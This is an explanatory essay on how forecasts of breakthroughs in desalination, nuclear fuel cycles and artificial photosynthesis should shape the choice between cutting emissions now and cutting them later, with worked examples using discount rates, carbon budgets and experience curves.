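# Forecasting Breakthroughs in Desalination, Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Artificial Photosynthesis, and What They Would Mean for Climate Policy

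## The three technologies and the argument that they would make emissions cuts cheaper

Desalination plants make fresh water from seawater. A nuclear fuel cycle is the route uranium takes from the mine, through a reactor, to burial or reuse. Artificial photosynthesis uses a man-made device to make fuel directly from sunlight and water, roughly as a leaf makes sugar. Industry already desalinates water and recycles some nuclear fuel on a large scale, while artificial photosynthesis is still almost entirely at the laboratory stage. Advocates of each technology hope for a large advance in the coming decades. These hopes matter for climate policy because a government that expects clean technology to become cheap has a reason to cut carbon dioxide emissions less now and more later.

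The time left to delay emissions cuts has been shrinking. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of the 1.5°C warming limit "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). By then, economists had been arguing for three decades about whether to cut emissions early or wait for better technology.

### What goes in and what comes out

A desalination plant uses electricity to separate seawater into fresh water and brine roughly twice as salty as the sea. Most new plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps press seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. Advocates hope desalinated water will be cheap enough for coastal cities and for farms, most of which cannot afford it now. The UN Development Programme essay *Will techno-optimism make us complacent?* mentions Manhat, an Abu Dhabi start-up that is developing a floating, solar-powered desalination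 device.

A nuclear reactor uses uranium fuel to produce heat, which is turned into electricity, and leaves spent fuel that stays radioactive for a very long time. In a once-through fuel cycle, the operator uses the fuel once and then disposes of it, although more than nine-tenths of it is still uranium. A closed fuel cycle separates the reusable uranium and plutonium and returns them to reactors repeatedly. Some designs also irradiate the long-lived radioactive atoms to turn them into shorter-lived or stable ones, a process called transmutation. Advocates hope to get many times more energy from each tonne of mined uranium and to leave waste that is dangerous for centuries instead of hundreds of thousands of years. *Power Struggle*, a 2009 New Republic article on the search for energy breakthroughs, reports that in 2008 the US Department of Energy hoped for a more modest advance, self-repairing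 reactor steel that would let plants run hotter and leave less waste.

Artificial photosynthesis uses sunlight to turn water, and sometimes carbon dioxide, into hydrogen or a carbon-based fuel such as methanol. In 2008 Daniel Nocera, a chemist at MIT, announced a cheap catalyst for splitting water with solar energy. He told The New Republic that splitting a third of an Olympic swimming pool of water every second would, in theory, meet the world's energy needs. The physics is about right, because the hydrogen from that much water carries about 13 trillion joules, and the world was then using not much more than that each second. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the equipment, and researchers still had to find ways to absorb sunlight more efficiently and store the hydrogen cheaply.

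### The economists' terms

*Abatement cost* is the cost of avoiding one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions. A coal plant emits about one tonne per megawatt-hour of electricity and a gas plant about half a tonne, as Kaufman (2026) notes in *What economists just don’t get about climate change*. Suppose gas power costs $10 more per megawatt-hour than coal power (an invented figure). Switching from coal to gas then avoids half a tonne for $10, an abatement cost of $20 per tonne.

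The *social cost of carbon* is the estimated money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts it at $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030, in 2020 dollars and at a 2% discount rate, according to the table reproduced in *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. A cut is worth making if it costs less than the harm it prevents, and the switch to gas costs far less. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) says such figures are probably too low, because any damage missing from the models counts as zero. The Cato Institute notes that the Trump administration has dismissed the whole practice of estimating this cost.

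The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which economists scale down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At 2%, $100 of flood damage fifty years from now counts as $37 today. Small changes in the rate have large effects. EPA's $230 estimate falls to $140 at 2.5% and rises to $380 at 1.5%. Market interest rates can help guide the choice of rate, but it also depends on how much people today owe future generations. *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy* (Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) treats the choice as one of the value judgements behind the social cost of carbon.

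The *carbon budget* is the total carbon dioxide that can still be emitted if warming is to stay below a chosen limit. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives a budget of 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, which is about three and a half years of emissions at the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,055 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 2°C, or some 24 years of emissions at the same rate. A device still in the laboratory therefore cannot prevent a breach of 1.5°C, but one that reached the market in the 2030s could still help keep warming below 2°C.

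A *backstop technology* is a carbon-free technology that could replace fossil fuels in unlimited amounts at a fixed price. One example would be a solar fuel available everywhere, in any quantity, for $4 a gallon (again an invented price). A backstop would cap abatement cost, since nobody would pay more to avoid a tonne of emissions than it costs to switch to the backstop. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) points out that William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for climate economics, simply assumed such a technology in 2013.

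A *breakthrough* is an advance that lowers a technology's cost well below what its past trend would give. Wind turbines have become up to 17% cheaper with each doubling of production, according to studies cited by The New Republic. Another 17% fall after the next doubling would continue that trend, whereas a 60% fall would be a breakthrough. People who predict breakthroughs do not always check the trend. A Project Syndicate column, written when solar panels cost about ten times as much as fossil fuels per unit of energy, predicted that research could close the gap in 20 to 40 years and called this a "technological miracle". The same column reported that solar prices were falling by about 50% a decade. At that pace, they would fall tenfold in about 33 years, so the gap could close within the predicted period without a breakthrough.

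### Three ways a technology can matter

A new technology can make emissions cuts cheaper, reduce the harm that warming does (adaptation), or remove a political or legal obstacle to a low-carbon energy source that already works. Advocates tend to call all of these "solutions", but the three technologies differ a good deal in which of these effects they would have.

Artificial photosynthesis should make emissions cuts cheaper. Batteries suit cars, but long-haul aircraft, ships and fertiliser plants need a fuel or a chemical feedstock, and the clean versions are expensive. If a solar device made hydrogen more cheaply than industry now makes it from natural gas, the cost of cutting emissions in those sectors would fall to zero or below.

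Desalination mainly helps people adapt to climate change. Cheap plants would supply water where warming brings drought, but they would not remove carbon dioxide from the air. They also need electricity, so building many more of them could raise emissions wherever the grid burns coal or gas. More efficient plants would save some emissions at existing sites. Beyond that, cheap desalination supports smaller emissions cuts only indirectly, by reducing the damage from drought. This would slightly lower the social cost of carbon, so some expensive cuts would no longer be worth making.

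Recycling nuclear fuel would matter mostly by removing waste as an obstacle to new reactors. A reactor emits almost no carbon dioxide while it runs, whatever happens to its fuel afterwards. Advocates expect that voters and legislators who object to the waste would accept more reactors if there were less of it, or if it decayed sooner. The obstacle is sometimes legal, as in California, which in 1976 barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of the waste. Recycling could also make emissions cuts cheaper if uranium became scarce and expensive. But if reactors are rare mainly because they cost too much to build, solving the waste problem will not lead to many more of them.

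### The case for waiting

The argument for delay is stronger than its opponents sometimes admit. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so eventual warming depends on the total emitted and very little on when it is emitted. Avoiding a tonne in 2045 does about as much to limit the final temperature as avoiding one today. If avoiding a tonne costs $200 today and a coming technology will do it for $50 (both figures are illustrative), then $200 would avoid one tonne now or four later, and spending it now would waste most of the money.

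Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds made the classic case for this view in *Nature* in 1996. They concluded that the cheapest way to stabilise atmospheric carbon dioxide is to stay close to business as usual for the early decades and then cut emissions steeply. *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement* (Tol, 1998) lists their four reasons. Power plants last for decades, and scrapping them early wastes capital. Technology will make the alternatives to fossil fuels cheaper. Discounting gives later costs less weight. Oceans and forests have more time to absorb carbon dioxide that is emitted early. Tol also found that cuts rose over time under a wide range of assumptions about technology, though they never started at zero. Even if steep cuts come later, somebody has to develop the cheap alternatives first, so the argument doesn't justify doing nothing in the meantime.

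Bjorn Lomborg is probably the best-known advocate of this position today. In *Climate Change Is Not an Apocalyptic Threat*, Lomborg (2024) recommends increasing green research spending fivefold to $100 billion a year and adopting a carbon tax that rises slowly, partly because later cuts will cost less. In the Nordhaus model that he uses, the tax would let warming reach 3.75°C by 2100. Climate damage and climate policy would together cost $122 trillion, compared with $140 trillion under no policy. This argument depends on the model's estimate that unchecked warming would cost only about 3% of GDP. Much larger damage would justify deeper cuts sooner.

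Others look to artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, conceded in September 2026 that the world would burn "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years' time, but advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI", according to Jacobin. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI, TechSpot reported. This argument is weaker than Lomborg's because it includes no estimate of the consequences if AI fails to solve the problem.

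### The case for cutting now

Critics of Wigley and his co-authors raised four objections, which Tol also sets out. Delay locks the economy further into fossil fuels, leaves less margin for error when nobody fully understands the climate, and probably means more damage from warming in the meantime. The fourth objection is that technology does not improve on its own. Michael Grubb, Lawrence Goulder and others argued that emissions cuts are the best stimulus to invention.

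The point about invention seems to me the crux.

A country loses little by waiting for prices to fall if progress comes with time or from research budgets, but if progress comes from building and selling the equipment, waiting delays the fall in price. Joseph Romm, a former US Energy Department official, told The New Republic that this kind of learning is arguably the most important way to reduce costs. Engineers find out where a turbine cracks, for example, by putting up turbines. Even Lomborg's favourite example supports deployment over waiting. He credits the catalytic converter, rather than restrictions on driving, with cleaning up car exhaust, but American carmakers fitted converters in the 1970s because the Clean Air Act set limits they could not otherwise meet.

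Kaufman agrees with the advocates of waiting that carbon dioxide accumulates, but reaches the opposite conclusion. If the total matters, the aim must be to bring future emissions close to zero, and the cheapest cut today may do little for that. Cheap gas replacing coal brought about two-thirds of the fall in US power-sector emissions between 2005 and 2019, but it left gas plants that will emit for years. Early spending on solar panels and batteries looked expensive per tonne of emissions avoided, but it helped make cuts cheaper worldwide.

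Another objection is that new technologies would arrive too late. Romm called it "absurd" to think that the world could invent, demonstrate and commercialise a new technology in the three or four decades available for replacing the energy system. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to the hopes for AI in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They see little reason to expect a machine with general intelligence in time, even if one could solve the climate crisis. Their scepticism about AI is open to dispute, but even if such a machine arrived soon, people would still need time to finance and build what it designed.

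A plan to delay emissions cuts also depends on later governments keeping to the target. Tol found that on the cheapest path, later generations usually pay a larger share of their income than earlier ones, which gives them a reason to relax the target.

Few people in this dispute recommend only research or only emissions cuts. Steven Chu, the physicist who became US energy secretary in 2009, wanted both Nobel-calibre advances and a cap on carbon. Edmonds, who co-wrote the 1996 paper, told The New Republic that investment in the underlying science and "policies that signal a limit on emissions" make breakthroughs more likely. People still disagree about how much to cut emissions in the meantime, which depends on how likely a given breakthrough is and how soon it would come.

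### What a usable forecast contains

A forecast can justify a smaller emissions cut today only if it includes a cost or performance level, a date, a scale of deployment and a probability. Most famous forecasts lack at least two of these.

A technology can perform well and still be too expensive to use widely, as happened with high-temperature superconductors. In 1986 two researchers at IBM in Zurich announced a ceramic that carried current with little resistance at temperatures far easier to reach than before, and investors began to imagine power lines with five times the capacity. The material did well in demonstrations, but The New Republic found that more than twenty years later nobody could make it cheaply enough for ordinary use.

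A forecast date for a technology is of little use without an estimate of how widely it will be used by then. Romm cites a 2001 study by the oil company Shell, which found that new primary energy sources have historically taken 25 years after their commercial introduction to reach 1% of the world market. At that pace, a solar fuel that went on sale in 2035 would reach 1% in 2060. Growth can be much faster once a technology is cheap. Solar and wind power, together with electric vehicles, now meet two-thirds of the increase in world energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project. But a device that is still in the laboratory has yet to go through the slow early years.

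Forecasters leave out probability more often than any other part of a forecast. Chu cut federal support for hydrogen cars in 2009 because, he said, they needed "four significant technological breakthroughs". If, for illustration, each breakthrough had an even chance and the four were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be one in sixteen.

To use invented numbers, a complete forecast might be that there is a 20% chance artificial photosynthesis will supply 50 million tonnes of hydrogen a year at $2 a kilogram by 2045. A finance ministry could estimate the saving if the forecast came true, weight it by the 20% chance, and compare the result with the harm from the extra emissions in the meantime.

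## How an expected breakthrough changes the choice between cutting now and later

Even with a complete forecast, a finance ministry needs a rule for deciding how much to cut emissions, and economists use two. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of each cut with the harm it prevents. Cost-effectiveness analysis starts from a fixed limit, such as 2°C of warming, and identifies the cheapest way to stay within it. A forecast of cheap technology affects today's cuts far more under a fixed limit than under cost-benefit analysis.

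### Judging each tonne by the harm it does

Suppose a factory can avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide today for $60, and that the tonne would do $100 of harm (both figures are invented). The cut is worth $40 more than it costs. Now suppose a device arriving in twenty years will avoid a tonne for $40. The device will be worth using then, but it won't remove a tonne emitted today, which will still be warming the planet, so the government should make both cuts.

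Cheaper technology has a small effect on today's decision because it changes the social cost of carbon. In most economic models, an extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world, so a tonne emitted now will do somewhat less damage if the world cuts emissions deeply later. Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2025) show formally in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* that when clean technology gets cheaper independently of climate policy, the best carbon tax is lower and emissions are higher at first, but long-run emissions and warming are both lower.

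William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, DICE, gives an idea of the size of the effect. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) uses it to estimate the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $66 a tonne if current policies continue and $50 if the world adopts the policy that cost-benefit analysis recommends. That policy also lowers warming in 2100 from 3.6°C to 2.6°C. So even the prospect of a whole degree less warming would rule out only cuts that cost between $50 and $66 a tonne. A breakthrough in a single technology would probably have a much smaller effect.

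DICE also contains a backstop technology, which Barrage and Nordhaus say could be solar or wind power, safe nuclear power or something not yet discovered. They set its 2050 price at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide (in 2019 dollars), the median from a group of more detailed energy models. The price falls by 1% a year until 2050 and by 0.1% a year after that, so DICE does not include a breakthrough.

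The $515 is the cost of cutting the last and hardest tonne. The cost-benefit policy cuts 39% of emissions in 2050, which requires a carbon price of only $115. The cost formula in the working-paper version, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), implies that if the backstop cost half as much, the same $115 price would be enough to cut about 60% of emissions. Under cost-benefit analysis, a breakthrough therefore mostly means deeper cuts once it has arrived. Lomborg relies on a cost-benefit model, yet he gives cheaper cuts in future as a reason to go slowly now. That reason is much stronger under a fixed limit.

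### Sharing out a fixed budget

Under a carbon budget, each extra tonne emitted today leaves one tonne less for later, so the choice between cutting now and cutting later depends on which tonne is cheaper to avoid. The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997), a technical paper from the UN's climate science panel, describes the problem as one of allocating the budget over time.

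Let c be the cost of avoiding one more tonne today. A government that waits T years must avoid an extra tonne then, at a cost of b if the breakthrough has happened and h if it has not. If the probability of the breakthrough is p, the expected later cost is (1 − p)h + pb. With a discount rate of r, a dollar spent in T years counts as 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. Waiting therefore pays when

c > [(1 − p)h + pb] / (1 + r)^T

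The later cost without a breakthrough, h, can be well above c even though technology generally improves, because the deferred tonne is added to all the cuts already due by then, after the easy ones have been made.

In an illustrative case, cutting now costs $60 (c), while cutting in 20 years costs $150 without a breakthrough (h) and $40 with one (b). At a 3% discount rate, $60 now is equivalent to $108 in 20 years, so waiting is cheaper if the expected later cost is below $108. That expected cost is $150 with no chance of a breakthrough and falls by $1.10 for each percentage point of probability, reaching $108 at about 38%. A ministry should therefore cut now if it gives the breakthrough a 20% chance, and wait if it gives it a 50% chance.

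This optimistically assumes that the new technology can eliminate every deferred tonne. A solar fuel could replace jet fuel, for example, but it would not stop the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off in a cement kiln. If the technology covers only half of the deferred tonnes, the other half still cost $150 each, so the average cost after a breakthrough is $95 per tonne instead of $40, and the break-even probability doubles to about 76%. If it covers less than 38%, waiting costs more than cutting now even when the breakthrough is certain.

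The discount rate matters just as much. The table repeats the calculation at the 2% rate used for EPA's $230 estimate and at DICE's starting rate of 4.5%.

| Discount rate | Break-even probability if the technology covers all deferred tonnes | If it covers half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | waiting never pays |
| 3% | 38% | 76% |
| 4.5% | 5% | 10% |

Two ministries could agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about waiting for it if they use different discount rates. In this example, at a discount rate above about 4.7%, cutting later costs less than cutting now even with no chance of a breakthrough.

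The rule applies to one tonne at a time. As a government defers more cuts, the ones it still makes today are the cheapest, while the later cuts grow in number and become more expensive. Eventually the two sides of the inequality are equal, and deferring more gains nothing. A confident forecast therefore usually justifies fewer cuts now, but seldom none. When costs are known in advance, the carbon price on the cheapest path rises each year at the discount rate. Economists call this the Hotelling rule, after Harold Hotelling, who derived it for mine owners.

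### Long-lived plant and the speed of change

The 1996 case for delay assumed a fixed ceiling on the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, by their own description considered the economy only "qualitatively" when they drew up their late-cutting emission paths. The estimates of how much money such paths would save came from other modelling studies, which the IPCC reviewed. Those studies found that cutting late cost less, given their assumptions.

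The argument for cutting later because oceans and forests absorb early emissions has weakened since then. For a carbon dioxide ceiling of 550 parts per million, the IPCC paper allowed 990 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100 on the late-cutting path and 870 billion on an earlier-cutting one. But governments now aim to limit temperature, which depends almost entirely on total emissions, so emitting early hardly increases the total allowed.

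The main reply came a year later, when Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) argued in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* that existing models made the energy system too easy to change. In their model, the cost of a cut depends on both its size and its speed. They tried timescales for change of 20 years, roughly the life of cars, refineries and power stations, and 50 years, which allows for buildings, roads and connected investments such as mines, ports and pipelines.

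With a ceiling of 450 parts per million and a 3% discount rate, delaying the first cuts from 1997 to 2020 raised the total cost by 25% on the shorter timescale and by 70% on the longer one. With a ceiling of 550, the same delay added only 3% and 10%. Both sides were therefore right about some targets, since delay added little to the cost only if the target was loose. Today's 2°C limit is closer to the 450 ceiling. In the 2023 version of DICE, meeting it means holding carbon dioxide to about 475 parts per million in 2100, and the level in 2025 was already about 430.

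Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed that technology made cuts 1% cheaper each year. In their equations, faster progress has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so their results also indicate the effect of more optimism about technology. With the 450 ceiling and the longer timescale, about two extra percentage points of progress a year would lower the best cut for 2020 from 24% of emissions to 20%. Loosening the ceiling to 550 would lower it to 7%. Expectations about technology therefore mattered much less than the target. But the model includes only steady progress, and a sudden breakthrough could have a larger effect.

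The break-even rule also ignores how long it takes to replace an energy system. In DICE, the share of emissions that policy eliminates can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years. Starting from today's 5%, the world would need 40 years to reach zero emissions, however cheap the technology. If emissions fell steadily to zero over those 40 years, they would total roughly 870 billion tonnes, leaving less than 190 billion tonnes of the 2°C budget, or about four years of emissions at the current rate. On these figures, if the world waited twenty years to start cutting, it would miss the 2°C limit even if the new technology were free, unless something also removed carbon dioxide from the air.

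Plants built during the wait also make a breakthrough less useful. By 2046, the owner of a gas plant that opened in 2030 will already have paid for its construction. To replace that plant, a new technology will have to cost less than the gas and upkeep alone, which is much harder than competing with a new gas plant. The IPCC paper recommended concentrating on the moment when equipment wears out and its owner has to replace it anyway, which is when choosing the clean version costs least.

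### Keeping choices open

The break-even rule also treats the decision as final. In practice, a government can revisit the decision when it knows more, and economists call the value of being able to do so option value.

Option value, which people often cite as a reason to wait, is a good reason not to lock money into one technology too soon, but it doesn't justify cutting emissions less. In an invented example, a plant built today would avoid emissions for 40 years at $60 a tonne, nearly all of it unrecoverable construction cost. A stopgap would avoid the same emissions for 20 years, after which the government could choose again. There is an even chance that a new technology will then cost $40 a tonne, and if it doesn't arrive, the government can still build the $60 plant. With the stopgap, the expected cost in the second 20 years is therefore $50 a tonne instead of $60. At a 3% discount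 rate, that saving is worth about $5.50 a tonne today, so the stopgap is the better choice if it costs less than about $65.50 a tonne. Both choices avoid the same emissions over the 40 years.

Emitting also limits later choices, because removing carbon dioxide from the air is expensive. To test how much this matters, Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed that the right ceiling was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, and that nobody would know which until 2020. The best cut for 2020 was 3% to 7% of emissions when the ceiling was certain to be 550, but 9% to 14% when 550 was only the average of the three possibilities. Cutting too much early wastes some money, but learning late that the ceiling is 450 requires rapid and very expensive cuts. In one of their cases, the best cut rose from 14% to 21% if the ceiling stayed unknown until 2035. Looking back on this work, Hourcade (2010)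 wrote that the result "changes drastically" once the target is uncertain.

An uncertain breakthrough has a similar effect, because if the technology fails, the government has to speed up its cuts late, much as it would if the ceiling turned out lower than expected. The expected-cost formula partly accounts for this through h. But h rises with the number of cuts a government has put off, so a calculation for one tonne understates the risk of deferring many.

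The IPCC paper objected to the choice between "act now" and "wait and see". It recommended asking which course is best for the next decade, given a long-term aim, and then asking again. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises that when nobody can put reliable numbers on a technology's progress, it is often right to spread research money across all the options until more is known.

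### When policy changes the forecast

The analysis so far has treated the chance of a breakthrough as fixed, but policy can change it. Economists call progress that results from policy "induced innovation." Its effect on the choice between cutting emissions now and later depends on whether the progress comes from deployment or from research.

If progress comes from deployment, the pattern that learning rates measure, avoiding a tonne today also makes later tonnes cheaper to avoid. If that benefit is worth $10 in the worked example, the net cost of the cut is $50, and the break-even probability rises from 38% to 54%. The true benefit could be much larger. Using cost-benefit analysis, Coppens and colleagues found that the best starting abatement cost was $73 a tonne higher when progress came from deployment than when it came independently of deployment. Almost all of the difference was a subsidy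 that would reward companies for the learning they pass on to others.

Learning can also favour waiting, because it makes later cuts cheaper. Under a fixed carbon budget, Coppens and colleagues found that the cheapest path delays more cuts than it would if technology stood still, but fewer than if technology improved on its own. Schwoon and Tol combined learning with the kind of inertia that Ha-Duong and colleagues had studied, and found that learning had a small and perhaps even negative effect on early cuts.

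If progress comes from research instead, funding the research is urgent, and most emissions cuts can wait for the results. Coppens and colleagues show that if research costs little relative to the whole economy, the best emissions path is the same as when technology improves by itself. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 abatement in the presence of induced technological change*, also found that induced innovation always lowers the best carbon tax under a fixed target. These results give some support to Lomborg's plan of more research now and a modest tax.

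Expecting a breakthrough is not a reason to have no climate policy in the meantime. The IPCC's Third Assessment Report noted that when progress comes from research, governments should introduce a carbon tax early even if most of the cuts come later. A company has little reason to develop a clean fuel if it doubts that anyone will ever have to buy one. Goulder's review, *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy*, reported that studies disagreed about timing in general, but all called for some immediate cuts to get technological change started.

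*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous, models scientists who choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology. They tend to choose the one that is already ahead, because it pays better. Without intervention, dirty technology keeps extending its lead. The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with research subsidies for clean technology. If the clean product is a close enough substitute for the dirty one, the subsidies can stop once clean technology has taken the lead. Delaying this policy is expensive in the model because the gap keeps growing.

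Coppens and colleagues point out that most models of this family assume each discovery makes the next one easier, but the cost records of many real technologies fit the opposite assumption, that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. I therefore trust the advice to redirect research early more than any particular estimate of how quickly clean technology would catch up.

Companies can learn from building more desalination plants and reactors. But artificial photosynthesis is not ready to deploy, and cutting emissions by other means would do little to make it cheaper, so for now it needs research money and perhaps a credible promise of a future market.

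Most of the models that inform policy leave this out. Coppens and colleagues surveyed 22 families of them and found that technology improves by itself in the majority, including DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge the problem in their 2023 working paper, writing that "the evidence is overwhelming that innovation responds to prices and regulations". DICE also has perfect foresight, as *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* explains, so it treats the costs of future cuts as known and cannot represent a breakthrough that might fail. Any DICE result that favours a slow start depends partly on these two assumptions.

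### Have promises of new technology caused delay?

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson of Lancaster University argue that hopes for new technology have already slowed climate policy. Their 2020 paper, *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, divides climate policy since about 1990 into five phases. In each phase, governments and scientists expressed the climate goal differently, and a new set of technologies seemed to bring it within reach.

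McLaren and Markusson conclude that each promised technology made limited climate action easier to defend, because better options seemed to be on the way. Around the 1992 Rio summit, the goal was to stabilise greenhouse gases, and the hopes included a nuclear revival, which led to only one more reactor in Britain. After the 1997 Kyoto summit, countries talked about percentage cuts in emissions, and the main hope became capturing carbon dioxide at power stations. By the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the goal was a set concentration of greenhouse gases, and modellers had added facilities that would burn crops or wood and bury the carbon dioxide. Carbon budgets followed, and then the temperature limits of the 2015 Paris agreement, which relied even more on removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

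Their evidence is strongest for the models, because we can see that adding carbon removal to a model reduces early emissions cuts and don't have to guess at anyone's motives. A model that finds the cheapest path and discounts future costs will replace early cuts with later removal whenever it assumes the removal will be cheap enough. This is the break-even rule again, usually applied as if the technology were certain to succeed.

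The evidence about governments is much weaker. The paper is a short historical account with mainly British examples, and McLaren and Markusson say that the patterns are "not tightly correlated" and that the delay was not necessarily intentional. Their most direct example is "CCS-ready" power stations, which developers designed so that carbon capture could be added later. They say this promise helped the construction of new fossil-fuel plants to continue, but they don't show that governments would have refused permission without it. Politicians who had already decided to go slowly could also have chosen whichever technology gave them an excuse, and McLaren and Markusson accept that influence ran in both directions.

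The choice of cases is also a problem, because most of the promises in the paper disappointed people, and solar power, which did better than forecasters expected, barely figures in it. A history of failed promises cannot establish how often promises lead to delay. Lancaster University's press release about the study, *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet*, says more bluntly than the paper that overreliance on such promises "is enabling delay". Establishing that would require comparing governments that faced similar costs and voters but had different expectations of technology, which McLaren and Markusson did not attempt.

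## How technological progress is forecast, and how accurate the methods have been

The break-even rule requires probabilities, dates and costs, which forecasters get by extending past cost trends, asking specialists for estimates, polling large panels of experts, or working out what physics allows. Extending trends has the best record, but it works only for products already on sale, which seriously limits its use for artificial photosynthesis.

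### Extending a cost trend

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, reported in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time total output doubled. Economists later found the same pattern in many other products and called it Wright's law, or the experience curve:

cost = C0 (x/x0)^−k

C0 is the cost when total output to date was x0, and x is total output at a later time. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^−k, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^−k. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates k at 0.38 for solar panels, which gives a learning rate of 23%. Its figures imply 44% for transistors and 5% for wind turbines. To make a forecast, an analyst estimates k from past costs and output, chooses a future level of output and calculates the cost.

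The learning rate is less constant than the formula suggests. The New Republic's figure of up to 17% for wind turbines is well above the 5% in Lafond's data. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind power averaged 35% to 46% over about five years in the late 2010s, two to four times its long-term rate. These figures are not all directly comparable, because Berkeley Lab tracked the cost of electricity, which also falls when a better turbine catches more wind. But the choice of rate makes a large difference to a forecast. After three more doublings, a 17% learning rate would leave the cost at 57% of its starting level, and a 40% rate would leave it at 22%.

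A simpler method assumes that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, regardless of output. Forecasters call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, though Moore's law did almost as well.

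Lafond and colleagues explain why the effects of production and time on cost are hard to separate. Total output of most products grows at a fairly steady rate, so a cost that falls with output also falls steadily with time. In their solar data, total output grew by about 37% a year and the price fell by about 11% a year. A learning rate of 23% predicts almost exactly that fall, but so does a time trend. Causation may also run the other way, since lower prices increase sales. The cost records therefore can't show whether technology gets cheaper because companies build it or because time passes, which is the central question in the dispute over waiting.

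### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly trend forecasts go wrong. They took cost records for 53 technologies, pretended to stand at a date in the past, and forecast later costs from the previous six years of data. They then compared 6,391 such forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead, with what happened. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error (in the logarithm of cost) is

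K² (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of the technology's usual year-to-year fluctuations, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term grows because random shocks accumulate. The second grows because any mistake in the estimated trend matters more each year. With five yearly changes to learn from, the typical error is about 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty.

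The real squared errors were about twice as large as the model predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond added this clustering to their model, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty remains even with good data. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of price changes to estimate about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a median price of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. It also implies about a 25% chance that panels will cost less than half the trend price, which would count as a breakthrough, and about a 25% chance that they will cost more than twice the trend price.

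Two features of these tests make the method look better than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement. One of these was American nuclear power, whose cost had doubled or tripled over the decades they plotted. Someone making a forecast in 1970 could not have known to leave it out. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, although they had less data at that range.

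The other problem affects Wright's law in particular. When Lafond and colleagues tested it on 51 technologies, they used companies' actual later output, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* reports that the energy models that supply such predictions are often wrong, with the worst errors for technologies that are just starting to spread.

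Way et al. (2022) made the best-known use of these methods in climate policy, forecasting energy costs under three scenarios. They concluded that a fast switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage. If they are right, many early emissions cuts would pay for themselves, which removes much of the case for waiting. But the result depends on Wright's law being causal, so that building more solar panels and batteries makes them cheaper. Lafond and colleagues, including Way et al.'s co-author J. Doyne Farmer, stress that the correlation between output and cost is well established but the causal link is not.

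### Before there is a product

Wright's law cannot forecast the cost of a device that nobody has sold. The cost of a hand-built laboratory cell is a poor guide to the price of a factory-made one, so the forecaster has no C0, and there is no series of falling costs from which to estimate k.

Forecasts based on guessed learning rates and starting costs can produce almost any answer. Suppose the cost of a new fuel device has to fall to a tenth of its starting level before anyone will buy it in bulk. Total output would have to grow about 1,300-fold at a learning rate of 20%, but nearly four million-fold at 10%. If the first commercial devices cost twice as much as expected, manufacturers would have to make 8.6 times as many to reach the same price, even at the 20% rate.

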